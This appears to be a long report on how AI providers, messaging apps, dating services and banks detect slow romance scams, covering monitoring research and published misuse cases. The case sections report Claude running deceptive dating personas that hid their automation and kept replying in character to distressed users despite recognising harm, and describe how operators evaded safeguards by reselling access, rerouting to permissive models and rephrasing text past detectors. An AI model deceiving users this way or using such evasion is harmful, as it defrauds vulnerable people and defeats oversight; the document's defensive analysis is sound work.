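The researchers measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that a harmful case scores higher than an innocent one. The buffer raised AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a version of Llama Guard that they had trained on examples of these requests, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger general-purpose model Llama-3-70B. The larger model may have been better at identifying what the stored requests had in common. All the detectors still produced many false positives when harmful requests were a small part of a user's history.

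The test also assumes that the provider can tell which requests come from the same user. In the invented office with five shared logins, the buffer would mix ten workers' requests, which might help detection because all ten are running the same fraud. But in a proxy service that resells access to many customers, the buffer would mix strangers' requests and could make an innocent customer look guilty.

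For romance fraud, the weakest part of the design is the score for each request. A request for a warmer translation of "I kept thinking about you" should score close to zero, so the buffer could fill with requests that the small model scores wrongly. A version for fraud would need to store different information, such as claims about the persona's life, the number of different recipients and any mention of money.

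### Finding one campaign across many accounts

The buffer cannot connect requests that arrive from different accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that can, and that works quickly enough to decide whether to answer a request. It has four steps:

1. **Score.** A standard monitor reads the new request and the conversation around it, and rates their suspiciousness from 0 to 1.
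2. **Embed.** Another model converts the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. **Cluster.** The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing group of similar requests. If the nearest centre is close enough, the request joins that group and the centre moves slightly towards it. If not, the request starts a new group.
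4. **Escalate.** In a few cases, a language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier ones in its group, including those from other accounts. It then decides whether to allow the request.

Most of the time saved comes from the third step. If a service has stored a million requests in 2,000 groups, each new request needs 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. Regularly re-sorting all the stored requests, as Anthropic's Clio system does to study how people use the company's models, would be too slow for live decisions.

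Escalation happens when the new request is suspicious, but not enough to refuse outright, or when several earlier requests in the group each scored moderately high and their combined score passes a threshold. This is rare enough that about 99% of requests take almost no longer than with a standard monitor.

The researchers tested the system on simulated cyberattacks, which they inserted into ordinary coding and web-browsing conversations. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test with five different samples of ordinary traffic. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false positive rate is the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refused something.

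| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

According to the paper's abstract, the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic becomes very large. These figures don't show that clearly, because the gap is 6 to 12 percentage points with light traffic and about 11 with heavy traffic, and the two tests used different false positive rates. Both monitors did catch fewer campaigns in heavier traffic at these settings. In heavy traffic, the stateful monitor could still catch 85% of campaigns if it refused something in 4.3% of benign conversations, while the standard monitor needed a false positive rate of 9.0% to catch as many.

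These rates would be difficult to accept in a large service. One of the heavy-traffic samples contained 272 attack conversations and 27,200 benign ones. A false positive rate of 1.47% means the monitor interrupted about 400 benign conversations in a sample that size. If only one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, the same 272 attacks would come with 2.7 million benign conversations, and the monitor would interrupt about 40,000 of them.

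Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, which revealed another source of false positives. Ambiguous requests stayed in a group's memory too long and made later, harmless requests look more suspicious. In response, the researchers removed duplicates and showed the final model only the most suspicious items.

In the exercise, related activity in other sessions also made the monitor more likely to flag a harmful request. Adding text from the same conversation helped only up to about 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This suggests that a company could learn more by comparing a suspicious conversation with others than by reading further back in it.

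### Would this work on friendly conversation?

The design has never had a published test on romance scams, but each step makes assumptions that can be checked against what scammers do.

Workers in scam offices repeat themselves because they follow playbooks, reuse personas and share successful prompts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that their monitor helps when related fragments leave repeated evidence. A romance-baiting operation that sends thousands of messages about the same successful trader probably leaves more repeated evidence than a group of hackers with one target.

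The scoring step is likely to fail. The system escalates a group only when several of its requests are already moderately suspicious. In a cyberattack, even a disguised fragment may involve passwords or unusual files. During courtship, scammers ask for help with good-morning messages, and the commercial filters that Gressel and colleagues tested found no real sign of fraud in such talk. Even a hundred requests that each score near zero would not trigger a review.

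Another problem with clustering by meaning is that messages about sleep, family and loneliness would form enormous groups, mostly from sincere people. The workers' requests would be as close to everyone else's as to one another.

A fraud monitor could instead compare the facts that make up a persona, such as a profession, a home town, a dead spouse and a plan to visit in June. It could group accounts that use the same unusual combination of facts for different recipients, then use a model to look for contradictions or requests for money. This should work best against autonomous personas, because their standing instructions contain the full life story. Accounts that only request translations of short messages might never provide enough facts to compare.

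A scammer can also ask a chatbot for a new biography for each target, which would remove the repetition. But workers would then have to remember forty different biographies or use software to keep track of them. Such software has its own repeated instructions, which give the provider of its model another pattern to look for.

### The limit that innocent groups impose

A better model would not solve all of these problems, because some innocent groups may behave exactly like guilty ones. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) shows how much this limits any detector. The paper is about competitors who copy a model's abilities by querying it from many accounts, but the result applies to any coordinated activity.

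Suppose a company tests each week's activity for a campaign. Let a be the test's false-alarm rate, which is the share of weeks without a campaign in which it raises an alarm anyway. Let p be the probability that an innocent group appears in a given week and looks identical to the guilty one. The test cannot distinguish between the two groups, so if it detects the guilty group with probability d, it also raises an alarm about the innocent one with probability d. These alarms alone happen in a share p × d of the weeks without a campaign, and the total can't exceed a. Therefore

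p × d ≤ a, which means d ≤ a ÷ p.

If such a group appears in half of all weeks, p is 0.5. A company that accepts false alarms in 5% of weeks then has at most a 10% chance (0.05 ÷ 0.5) of detecting the campaign. If it accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the limit falls to 2%. If the innocent group appears every week, the test does no better than an alarm that goes off at random.

The limit doesn't apply if the company obtains evidence on which the groups differ, such as who paid for the accounts or what the people at the other end believe. Even a small difference eventually helps. In the best possible test, the average number of weeks before detection is approximately

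ln(1 ÷ a) ÷ D,

where D measures how much evidence one week of the campaign provides (the average natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio). If a typical week multiplies the odds of guilt by about 1.65, D is 0.5. With a set at 1%, detection takes about nine weeks. That is too late for a target whom the scammers rob after a fortnight, but it could protect people the same office contacts later.

Khilar also ran experiments on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar treated each scrambled IP address as an account and added 50 accounts that jointly collected answers to mathematics problems. The detectors looked for accounts whose topics shifted together. In 17 weeks of data that Khilar had not used to design them, three versions caught these simple campaigns 86–100% of the time, with false alarms in about 2% of cases. In earlier data, methods that judged each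 account separately caught almost none.

As the theory predicts, innocent teams set off false alarms. When three or ten accounts worked through a standard set of test questions, as a company might do to evaluate a model, one detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks. It measured whether accounts shared an interest, but not the reason they shared it. By one measure, ordinary users also behaved about twice as much alike in the later data as in the earlier data, so a company would have to keep measuring what is normal.

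The guilty accounts were 14–50% of those examined, a far larger share than a real service would have. When guilty accounts made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both kept false alarms low and caught many campaigns. This makes it less likely that searching all of a provider's traffic would find a scam office.

The software worked much better when it started from known suspect accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96–100% of all the campaign's accounts, although Khilar had also given it the size of the campaign and set its thresholds under ideal conditions. A report from a victim or another company could provide those first accounts, much as a lead from WhatsApp prompted one of OpenAI's investigations of a Cambodian scam network.

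### A translation bureau, a companion app and a scam office

Three invented businesses, all customers of the same model provider, show how these ideas work together. A translation bureau has 30 employees, and one of its clients is an agency that introduces people from different countries. A companion app offers a friendly AI character called Ava and tells users that she is an AI. A scam office runs romance-baiting schemes.

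| What the provider might see | Translation bureau | Companion app | Scam office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affectionate messages to many strangers | Yes, for the agency's clients | Yes | Yes |
| One life story, many recipients | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Activity in shifts | Yes | No, Ava answers at any hour | Yes, unless software answers |
| Shared payment or network details | Yes | Yes | Often, unless the office hides them |
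| Administration | Invoices and deadlines | Subscriptions and complaints | Perhaps fines, debts and lists of targets |
| Money moves from the recipient to the sender | No, clients pay the bureau | Yes, as an advertised fee | Yes, through a false investment |

OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group of accounts that was translating and writing short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. Much of this work would look normal in a translation bureau. A detector that looked for love letters to strangers, regular shifts and a shared payment card would flag the bureau too.

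The provider can best tell them apart by comparing senders. Each of the bureau's clients should have a stable life story and a limited number of correspondents, while the scam office tells the same few life stories to hundreds of people. This comparison works only if the requests contain enough personal detail. A scam worker who pastes in one sentence at a time for translation may look just like one of the bureau's employees.

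Comparing senders would make the companion app look worse than the scam office, because Ava tells everyone the same life story. She also asks how users slept and remembers their sisters, and a scam office that automated its persona could produce nearly identical conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of deceptive dating apps where this has already happened. The personas' instructions read like those of an ordinary companion or role-play app, and no single exchange showed the deception.

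Legal companion apps operate every week, so p in Khilar's formula is close to 1 for any scam persona that imitates one perfectly, and a detector limited to the text would have almost no value against it. Real imitations may be imperfect, because a scam persona has to deny being an AI when someone asks seriously, and at some point it has to prepare the target to send money or hand the conversation to someone who will do that. But some honest role-play apps are also set up so that their characters never mention AI, so a denial is weaker evidence of a scam than it seems.

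Ava differs from the fraudulent persona in what users have been led to believe, and the provider has to look outside its own traffic to find that out. It could read the app's advertising, create an account and ask Ava whether she is human, or check where the payments go. The scam office is easiest to identify when it puts its staff fines, list of targets and love letters in the same account. If it uses the model only for translation, the provider may have to ask the customer whose letters it is translating. The bureau could name the introduction agency, which the provider could then contact.

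## What AI companies' published cases show

OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of fraud operations they have found among their own customers. These accounts are the best public evidence of how model providers discover slow scams. In each case, the company starts investigating because of a lead, then finds evidence that convinces it the customer is committing fraud. The companies usually describe the evidence in detail but often leave out the lead.

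### A dating service full of AI personas

Anthropic published its most detailed romance case in September 2026 under the label GTG-15001. (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's term for people it has observed abusing AI.) An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, with averages of about 500 per persona and at most 94 per person.

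The studio also recruited real people and mixed their profiles into the same feed, with roughly three AI personas for each real person. These workers did what Claude could not, such as making live video calls and following users on social media. When a worker received a message, a small model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one to send it. The studio paid workers per message, call and follow. A video call therefore proved that the person was real, but not that they had written any of the messages.

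Users paid for the conversation itself, buying coins in the app to refill a quota that matching and messaging used up. The personas didn't need to ask for a loan or recommend an investment, so the chats could stay friendly throughout. A detector that looked only for something like Mark's request for £4,000 might never have flagged them.

The studio instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. But the prompt looked like an ordinary companion app's, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payment scheme. Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange the company sampled. In a few, users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, and Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but still replied in persona. A monitor that read both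 the reasoning and the replies might have flagged these conversations, though probably for the user's distress rather than for fraud.

The clearest evidence lay outside the conversations. The apps' software invented likes and visitors, played pre-recorded "video" when no worker was free, and tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot. The studio's documentation described an interface that switched on only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app. The developers also varied the names inside the code to keep the stores from linking the apps, and they could hide a route to outside payment companies during reviews. An honest companion app does not need most of this. Because the studio also used Claude for programming, Anthropic may have found some of this evidence in its coding requests, though the company does not say so.

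Anthropic also does not say what first drew its attention to the studio. It does not offer Claude in China, and it says the studio bought access through Chinese resellers, which route many customers' requests through changing accounts. It also says its general measures against account abuse often catch accounts on such networks. Anthropic may therefore have first noticed the studio for breaking its access rules, before it knew about the dating apps.

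Anthropic also does not say when the operation began or exactly when it banned the accounts, although the report's dates place the ban between April and August 2026. It passed details to Apple, Google and other AI companies, but does not say whether Apple or Google removed the apps or whether anyone told the users. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) pointed out in *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026) that Anthropic had not named the studio or given a figure for losses, and that nobody outside the company had verified the findings.

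### A bot for scammers

Anthropic calls the dating network a "cousin" of a case in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), in which the customer sold tools to scammers instead of running the scam. The customer operated a bot on the messaging app Telegram that offered several companies' models and had more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot advertised Claude as its "high EQ" (high emotional intelligence) model. It wrote replies for different stages of a romance scam, improved profile pictures, and supported several languages for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. One user asked it how to compliment a potential victim.

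A request for a compliment looks harmless to Anthropic. But the bot's marketing openly offered help with romance scams, and anyone on Telegram could find it. An independent researcher alerted Anthropic to the bot. In the same report, the company describes bans or new safeguards for several other cases, but no action for this one.

Some of those other cases show that Anthropic can find abusive customers without outside help. It found one malware developer with its usage-analysis system, Clio. It also banned two of four accounts linked to a North Korean hacking campaign before they had sent any prompts, and the hackers abandoned the other two. Those hackers had used internet addresses and domains that Google and a security company had already reported. Unusual code and known addresses are easier to search for than the compliments in a romance scammer's messages.

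### OpenAI's scam offices

OpenAI's cases mostly involve people using ChatGPT as an assistant. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of accounts, probably in Cambodia, that wrote and translated messages for romance-baiting scams. The scammers replied to public posts by men who seemed to be over 40, often doctors or other medical workers. Many of the posts were about golf, and some were years old. Within a few days of starting a private conversation, the scammers usually suggested moving to a more secure app.

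The scammers gave ChatGPT detailed biographies of the young women they were pretending to be, including a name, education, job, hobbies and usually an interest in online investing. They then pasted in parts of their chats with victims, which included growing affection, boasts about profits made on a relative's advice, encouragement to move money into a trading app, and excuses when a victim tried to withdraw it. A model provider can therefore sometimes see scammers taking a victim's money as well as the courtship. Anyone who read enough of these chats could have recognised the fraud, but OpenAI does not say whether the text prompted its investigation.

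The October 2025 cases involved networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. One Cambodian operation sent bulk text messages to American numbers, including an OpenAI investigator's. The message led to a WhatsApp group in which about six people seemed to be discussing investments. The scammers had written the messages of both the "expert" and all the hesitant or enthusiastic investors, and had translated the conversation from Chinese in a single block. Each participant's messages might look normal in the group, but one customer had submitted all of them for translation. Workers at the Myanmar centre, which used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitories, also asked about the criminal penalties for online scams.

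In February 2026, OpenAI described a fake dating agency, which it called "Date Bait", aimed at Indonesian men. The scammers bought social media adverts for a club, "Klub Romantis", and targeted them with keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". The adverts led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman and relationship the man wanted, and sent him to Telegram. There, workers using ChatGPT took over much of the conversation, with some automation. A "mentor" pressed him to complete a series of tasks that required payment, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit, before demanding one last large payment.

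The scammers called that payment the "kill". They used ChatGPT to write daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and the amount they hoped to take. One letter demanded Rp 20.5 million to correct an invented data error. (OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at recent exchange rates it is closer to $1,200.) In a few cases, users identified themselves as scam workers. One gave his occupation as "scammer" when he asked for tax advice.

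OpenAI's most recent case, from July 2026, concerns a network in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. Workers held long romantic conversations under false identities, and some used dating personas to introduce fake investments in cryptocurrency and gold. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. It found the network had also generated images of passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and a trading screen. Other users kept records of employees' debts, fines and salary deductions, or wrote adverts for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and work permits.

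Some of the conversations that exposed the Poipet organisation also mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts, which suggests that some of the people typing were trafficking victims. Closing their accounts does not free them, so it matters that OpenAI also sent information to the authorities.

The table compares the six cases by the date on which the company published them.

| Case | Use of the model | Most revealing evidence disclosed | Source of the lead | Action taken | Known harm |
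|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance-baiting accounts, Cambodia (February 2025) | Translating and writing comments and chats | Affection followed by investment advice and withdrawal fees | Not stated | Ban; findings shared with other companies | Chats mention transactions of thousands of dollars |
| Telegram bot, probably Chinese-run (August 2025) | Writing replies for scammers | The bot's marketing | Independent researcher | Not stated | Unknown; over 10,000 monthly users |
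| Networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria (October 2025) | Translation, personas, fake group chats, office work | One customer writing every voice in a group; dormitory lists | One network texted an investigator; otherwise not stated | Ban; leads exchanged with Meta | Not stated |
| Fake dating agency, Cambodia (February 2026) | Adverts, automated receptionist, translation, reports | "Kill" reports; users who said they were scammers | Not stated | Ban | Perhaps hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day |
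| Poipet network, Cambodia (July 2026) | Personas, translation, images, staff records | Forged documents; workers' debts and fines | WhatsApp | Ban; findings shared with companies and authorities | Perhaps hundreds of targets; total losses unknown |
| Dating apps, China (September 2026) | Running personas and building the apps | Resold access; features for deceiving app stores | Not stated | Ban; Apple, Google and AI companies informed | At least 25,000 people contacted; losses unknown |

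### What gave the campaigns away

OpenAI has also published cases of two related scams. In one, also from February 2025, fake "mentors" persuaded jobseekers to pay fees before they could collect their supposed earnings. OpenAI investigated it after a tip from Meta, which owns WhatsApp. The other is the network of fake law firms mentioned earlier, which also used ChatGPT to forge bar association membership cards and attorney registration records. OpenAI does not say how it learned of the network.

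The companies have published eight cases, counting the October 2025 networks as one. They name the source of the lead in three, all outside tips from Meta, WhatsApp and the independent researcher. The text message that reached an OpenAI investigator also came from outside the company's monitoring, although OpenAI does not say that the message started that investigation.

No company says in any of the eight cases that friendly or romantic text alone led it to the scammers. A good-morning message contains nothing alarming for a classifier to block, but text can start an investigation when it is alarming in itself. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making a virus more dangerous, and the block led investigators to a platform that was evading the company's restrictions.

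Once the companies were looking, they found several kinds of evidence. Three of the eight cases involved office administration (Myanmar, the dating agency and Poipet), and two involved forged credentials or legal papers (Poipet and the fake lawyers). Anthropic describes a violation of its access rules in the dating-app case. The February 2025 romance-baiting accounts are the best example of a fraud recognisable from the chats themselves, but even there the clearest signs came when the talk turned to money.

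This is only weak support for the argument that courtship by itself reveals little, because OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason to keep their detection methods secret from scammers, who also read these reports. A classifier could have found some of these networks from their messages without either company disclosing it.

Administrative records may also seem more useful than they are. A scam office that asks ChatGPT to calculate workers' fines is much easier to catch than one that uses it only for translation and keeps its accounts in a spreadsheet, so the published cases would include many careless offices even if most offices were careful.

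### How late the companies acted

None of the reports gives both the date a campaign first contacted a target and the date the company first suspected it, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay. The reports do show that the bans came too late for some victims. The February 2025 chats already mentioned transactions of thousands of dollars, the Poipet users discussed individual victims' losses, and the fake dating agency was marking cases as closed after taking the largest payment it could get.

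The bans may still have come early enough to protect other people. After OpenAI shared what it knew about the romance-baiting accounts, Meta concluded that they seemed to come from a newly established compound. A ban at that point cannot recover the first victims' money, but it can disrupt the operation before it grows.

The scale of the harm is uncertain because OpenAI's main evidence is what scammers typed into ChatGPT, and workers may exaggerate their results to please their managers. OpenAI introduces the dating agency as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but its later assessment of impact says only that the scammers may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time, and that it could not verify their claims. The second statement is safer because many targets never pay. In February 2025, OpenAI saw some targets identify the scam or tell the scammer to leave them alone.

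### What the published cases leave out

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found so far, not typical misuse. Insiders described a more ordinary method to Gressel and colleagues, in which workers paste love letters into a chatbot for translation. Published cases probably underrepresent this method because it is neither notable nor novel.

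Between early 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 malicious networks, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. That total covers state propaganda and hacking as well as scams. It can't be used to calculate recall, because nobody knows how many networks OpenAI missed. The reports also don't estimate how often investigators suspected innocent customers.

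In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. The true ratio could be lower, because a scammer who asks for a friendlier sentence is harder to recognise than someone who asks "Is this a scam?"

The questions that scam targets ask chatbots could be useful for detection. OpenAI says that for every scam operation in its October report, it saw ChatGPT help people recognise that scam and advise them on staying safe. A target who pastes in a conversation may give the model far more context than the scammer did. However, people have to be suspicious before they ask, and victims of slow romance scams often are not.

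### After a ban

OpenAI reports that scammers who lose their accounts very often try to start again, with some changes to avoid detection. Some operations in Cambodia told ChatGPT to remove em dashes from its answers, probably because many people regard them as a sign of AI writing. When WhatsApp closed one network's investment groups, the scammers used ChatGPT to write messages telling targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. A target who believes this may feel sorry for the scammers and may follow them to a new group.

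The best-documented case of an operator returning after a ban involves a biology platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The operator also changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models, and tested each update to make sure it didn't send Claude prompts that Claude would refuse. Romance scammers could return in the same way, and would have less need to reroute requests because Claude did not refuse to play the dating personas.

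Resellers of AI access make it easier for banned scammers to return. According to Anthropic, resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities, fake or stolen payment cards, and access keys stolen from legitimate customers. One relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers at once. A scam office that buys access this way is hidden among the relay's other customers, and if the provider closes the relay, the office can switch to another. Anthropic saw a similar move, on the scale of a company, when it banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, who were copying Claude's abilities. The traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts.

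Anthropic has responded by trying to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts so that it can ban them together. It can also require users to verify their identity when their accounts show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. This makes each new account harder to obtain, although scam offices already buy identities for dating profiles and could use some of them to pass verification.

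Scammers can also switch models, and software such as CloudSeven, described earlier, makes this easy. The dating-app studio already used models from several companies for different jobs, so Anthropic had to involve the other companies to disrupt the whole operation.

Downloadable models are harder to deal with because scammers can run them on their own computers, where no provider sees the conversation. Anthropic found a similar arrangement in a case unrelated to fraud. A consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Banning the consultant's account stopped further development with Claude but did not affect the system already in use.

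Romance scams may be especially easy to move to local models, because friendly conversation does not seem to need the strongest AI. Anthropic found no use of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in any of its fraud cases, and a small model was good enough to suggest the dating workers' replies. The managers who told workers to avoid Chinese models feared government surveillance, but a model running on the compound's own computers would not have to send the chats to anyone. That would leave the companies that carry the scam's messages and payments to detect it.

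## What messaging apps, dating services and banks can detect

In the romance-baiting version of Mark's story, Helen meets him on a dating app and follows him to WhatsApp on day 16. On day 41 he offers to show her how he trades, and she opens an account on a site he recommends. To fund the account, she sends money from her bank to a genuine cryptocurrency exchange, buys coins there and forwards them to an address the site gives her.

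The dating service holds Mark's profile, his registration details and the first 16 days of chat. WhatsApp knows his phone number and when he writes to Helen, but it can't read the messages. The company that hosts the trading site could notice that the site is a copy of others it has already removed. The exchange sees a new customer who buys coins and immediately sends them all elsewhere, and it may recognise the destination from earlier complaints. Helen's bank sees her pay a legitimate company.

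*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a real scam that took a similar route much faster. The study's software uses a language model to pose as a possible victim, while people check its replies. A scammer posing as a Ukrainian beautician contacted "Jason", an invented 53-year-old software engineer, on the social network Truth Social. On day 5, after only 12 messages, the scammer suggested moving to WhatsApp or Telegram, which left Truth Social little time and few messages in which to detect the scam. The scammer then checked in daily, sent a link to a bitcoin magazine and offered to teach Jason about investing. On day 12 the scammer pressed him to install a trading app from outside the official app store, so no store had reviewed it.

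Many scams never involve a dating service. Acharya and Holz analysed 2,570 victims' accounts, of which 1,593 described how the scammer first made contact. They named 16 platforms, most often WhatsApp (508), Instagram (201), Telegram (198), Facebook (197) and Tinder (95). Another 110 mentioned a text message without naming an app. The four dating services on the list, Tinder, Match, Hinge and Plenty of Fish, all belong to Match Group and account for 204 first contacts, or 13% of the 1,593.

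These counts come from searches for platform names, so someone who met a scammer on Tinder but wrote mainly about WhatsApp may appear under WhatsApp. The accounts also come from databases of cryptocurrency abuse, which would miss ordinary romance fraud. Even so, safeguards on dating services alone would probably not affect most romance-baiting.

### What encryption leaves visible

End-to-end encryption scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipient can access them, according to Meta's *Our Approach to Safer Private Messaging* (2021). Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger use it by default. Telegram uses it only in optional "secret chats", so the company could read most of the conversations that scammers move there.

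An encrypted messaging service still has to deliver each message, so it can collect a good deal of information without reading any. Schneier (2020), in *Facebook Announces Messenger Security Features that Don't Compromise Privacy*, quotes a report that Messenger's abuse detection used only this kind of information: who writes to whom, when, how often, and other account details. Account age is one such detail. A three-week-old account that sends hundreds of first messages is more suspicious than a ten-year-old account that does the same.

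A service can also look for scams by checking whether an account's contacts write to each other. Suppose Mark's account writes to 40 women. Probably none of them write to each other, because they are strangers. An ordinary person's contacts include relatives, colleagues and friends who know one another. An estate agent's clients are also strangers to one another, but they usually contact the agent first or at least reply. If Mark wrote first to all 40 women and most ignored him, an innocent explanation is less likely.

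Facebook is testing alerts on friend requests from suspicious accounts, using simpler signals such as few mutual friends and a profile that gives a different country (Meta, 2026). A sincere stranger writing from abroad would show both signs too. Meta also says it removed 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts associated with scam centres in 2025. That figure indicates the scale of the problem but doesn't measure what share of such accounts Meta found.

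Contact patterns are most informative at the start, when workers write to many strangers. After a junior worker hands a target to a specialist, the specialist's account may have only a few long conversations, as a quiet person's account might. By then the service depends more on reports from users. Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger* explains that reporting an encrypted chat forwards its recent messages to the company for review. The company can then look for accounts linked to the one reported. But a target who doesn't suspect a scam, such as Helen, won't report it.

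### Detectors on the user's phone

Encryption protects a message until it reaches the recipient's phone, which has to unscramble it for display. A small model on the phone can read the same text and warn the owner without sending the conversation to anyone. Three large messaging services now offer something like this.

Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* announced scam detection for Google Messages in March 2025. The feature looks for suspicious patterns in texts from people outside the user's contacts, and it keeps checking after the first message because the scams it targets begin with harmless-seeming messages. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* reports that the feature is now available in more than 20 countries. On the latest flagship phones in the US, Canada and the UK, Google's Gemini model now runs on the phone to catch romance-baiting in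 particular.

WhatsApp's version, Scam Alert, is newer. Meta (2026) says that when a user switches it on, the phone downloads a model that Meta trained on scam conversations reported by users. If the model flags a message from someone who isn't in the user's contacts, the user sees a warning that the sender can't see. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing Scam Alert as a limited beta feature* (2026) reports that some Android testers had the feature in late August.

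According to Malwarebytes' *Meta boosts scam protection on WhatsApp and Messenger* (2025), Messenger first checks messages on the phone itself and flags suspicious ones from unknown accounts. The user can then choose to send recent messages to Meta for a fuller review by AI.

| Service | Chats it checks | On by default | What can leave the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Messages | Texts from non-contacts | Yes | Sender details and recent messages, if the user reports the chat |
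| WhatsApp Scam Alert | Messages from non-contacts | No | Anonymous counts; messages only if the user reports or shares them |
| Messenger | Chats with new contacts | First check is automatic | Recent messages, if the user agrees to an AI review |

All three focus on unfamiliar senders. This avoids warning people about their own families, but it works poorly against slow fraud. Helen will probably save Mark's number within days of moving to WhatsApp, and a detector limited to non-contacts would stop checking him weeks before he mentions trading. Google's detector also covers only text messages, so it can't check the conversation after a scammer moves the target to WhatsApp.

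None of the companies gives a recall or false positive rate for these detectors. Google's *Use Scam Detection*, which covers the related feature for phone calls, says only that the feature is not 100% accurate. Google has also publicised a comparison it funded that ranked Android phones above the iPhone for protection against scams. The comparison scored each phone's safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't show how many romance scams any one of them would catch.

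Meta plans to judge Scam Alert by how many warnings the model shows and how users respond to them. It would pool both counts from many phones and add random noise so that they reveal nothing about any one person. Meta calls the response count essential for measuring the false positive rate, but for romance fraud it could be badly misleading because it records what the user believes. If 700 of 1,000 people who receive correct warnings mark the chat as trusted, the result looks the same as 700 false alarms. The count also misses scams that never triggered a warning.

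Once a user marks a chat as trusted, Scam Alert never flags it again. A target who dismisses a warning this way on day 20 will get no warning on day 41. The user can also choose to send Meta the last five messages from the trusted chat to improve the model, and some of these supposedly innocent examples could come from scammers.

Meta is publishing the model so that outside researchers can confirm that it looks only for scams. A public log run by another company records every version, and the phone rejects any version that isn't in the log. This should prevent Meta from secretly sending one person a different model. But scammers can download the model too. They could test a message against it and ask a chatbot to rephrase the message until no warning appears.

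### Checks on dating services

A dating service can check who is registering before a conversation starts. Match Group's Face Check requires a short video selfie. Software checks that a live person is present, compares the face with the profile photographs, and looks for the same face on other accounts. According to Match Group's *Tinder to Expand Facial Verification Feature Across the U.S* (2025), Tinder required Face Check of new users in seven countries and California by October 2025. Match Group has since extended it to Hinge, according to DatingNews.

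The company reports that users' exposure to potential "bad actors" fell by more than 60%, and reports of them by more than 40%. These are the only field results any of these services has published. They are encouraging, but they combine the effects of Face Check with those of other safety measures introduced around the same time. "Bad actors" also includes spammers and automated profiles, so romance fraud could have fallen by more or less than these figures.

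Face Check should work well against stolen photographs. The scam office described earlier, with 100 dating profiles, would need 100 different faces. Face Check can't stop someone who shows their own face and lies about everything else, as the real workers on the Chinese dating apps could have done. Match Group gives no figure for how often face-swapping software gets past the check.

The company also monitors conversations. Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *How Match Group is Strengthening Safety Measures to Protect Users From Scams* describes prompts that appear when a chat contains signs of romance fraud, such as a sudden request for money or pressure to act. These prompts help if the scammer asks for money inside the app, but Mark waited until he and Helen had moved to WhatsApp.

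Little evidence about detection comes from outside the companies. For AARP's *Match.com Review*, testers created a profile with an AI-generated photograph, and Match caught it after an hour. That is a good result for one profile, but about 15% of the Match users AARP surveyed had come across a fake profile or an attempted scam. In a letter to Match Group, US senators Hassan and Blackburn quoted former staff who said that rooting out scammers was never an adequately resourced priority. The letter also cites a 2019 lawsuit in which the FTC accused the company of using messages from likely fraudsters to sell subscriptions. Match Group says it has permanently stopped those practices.

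### What a bank sees

The best evidence on banks comes from *Combating romance fraud* (2025), for which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined 60 confirmed cases at six banks and payment firms, with losses from £100 to £428,249. In 85% of them, the scammer had met the victim online. The firms typically saw nothing until the first payment.

That payment was often small, which made it look like the customer's normal spending. It also made the scammer a known payee, and bank software is less likely to flag payments to someone the customer has already paid. One victim made 403 payments over a year and lost more than £72,000 before the bank noticed.

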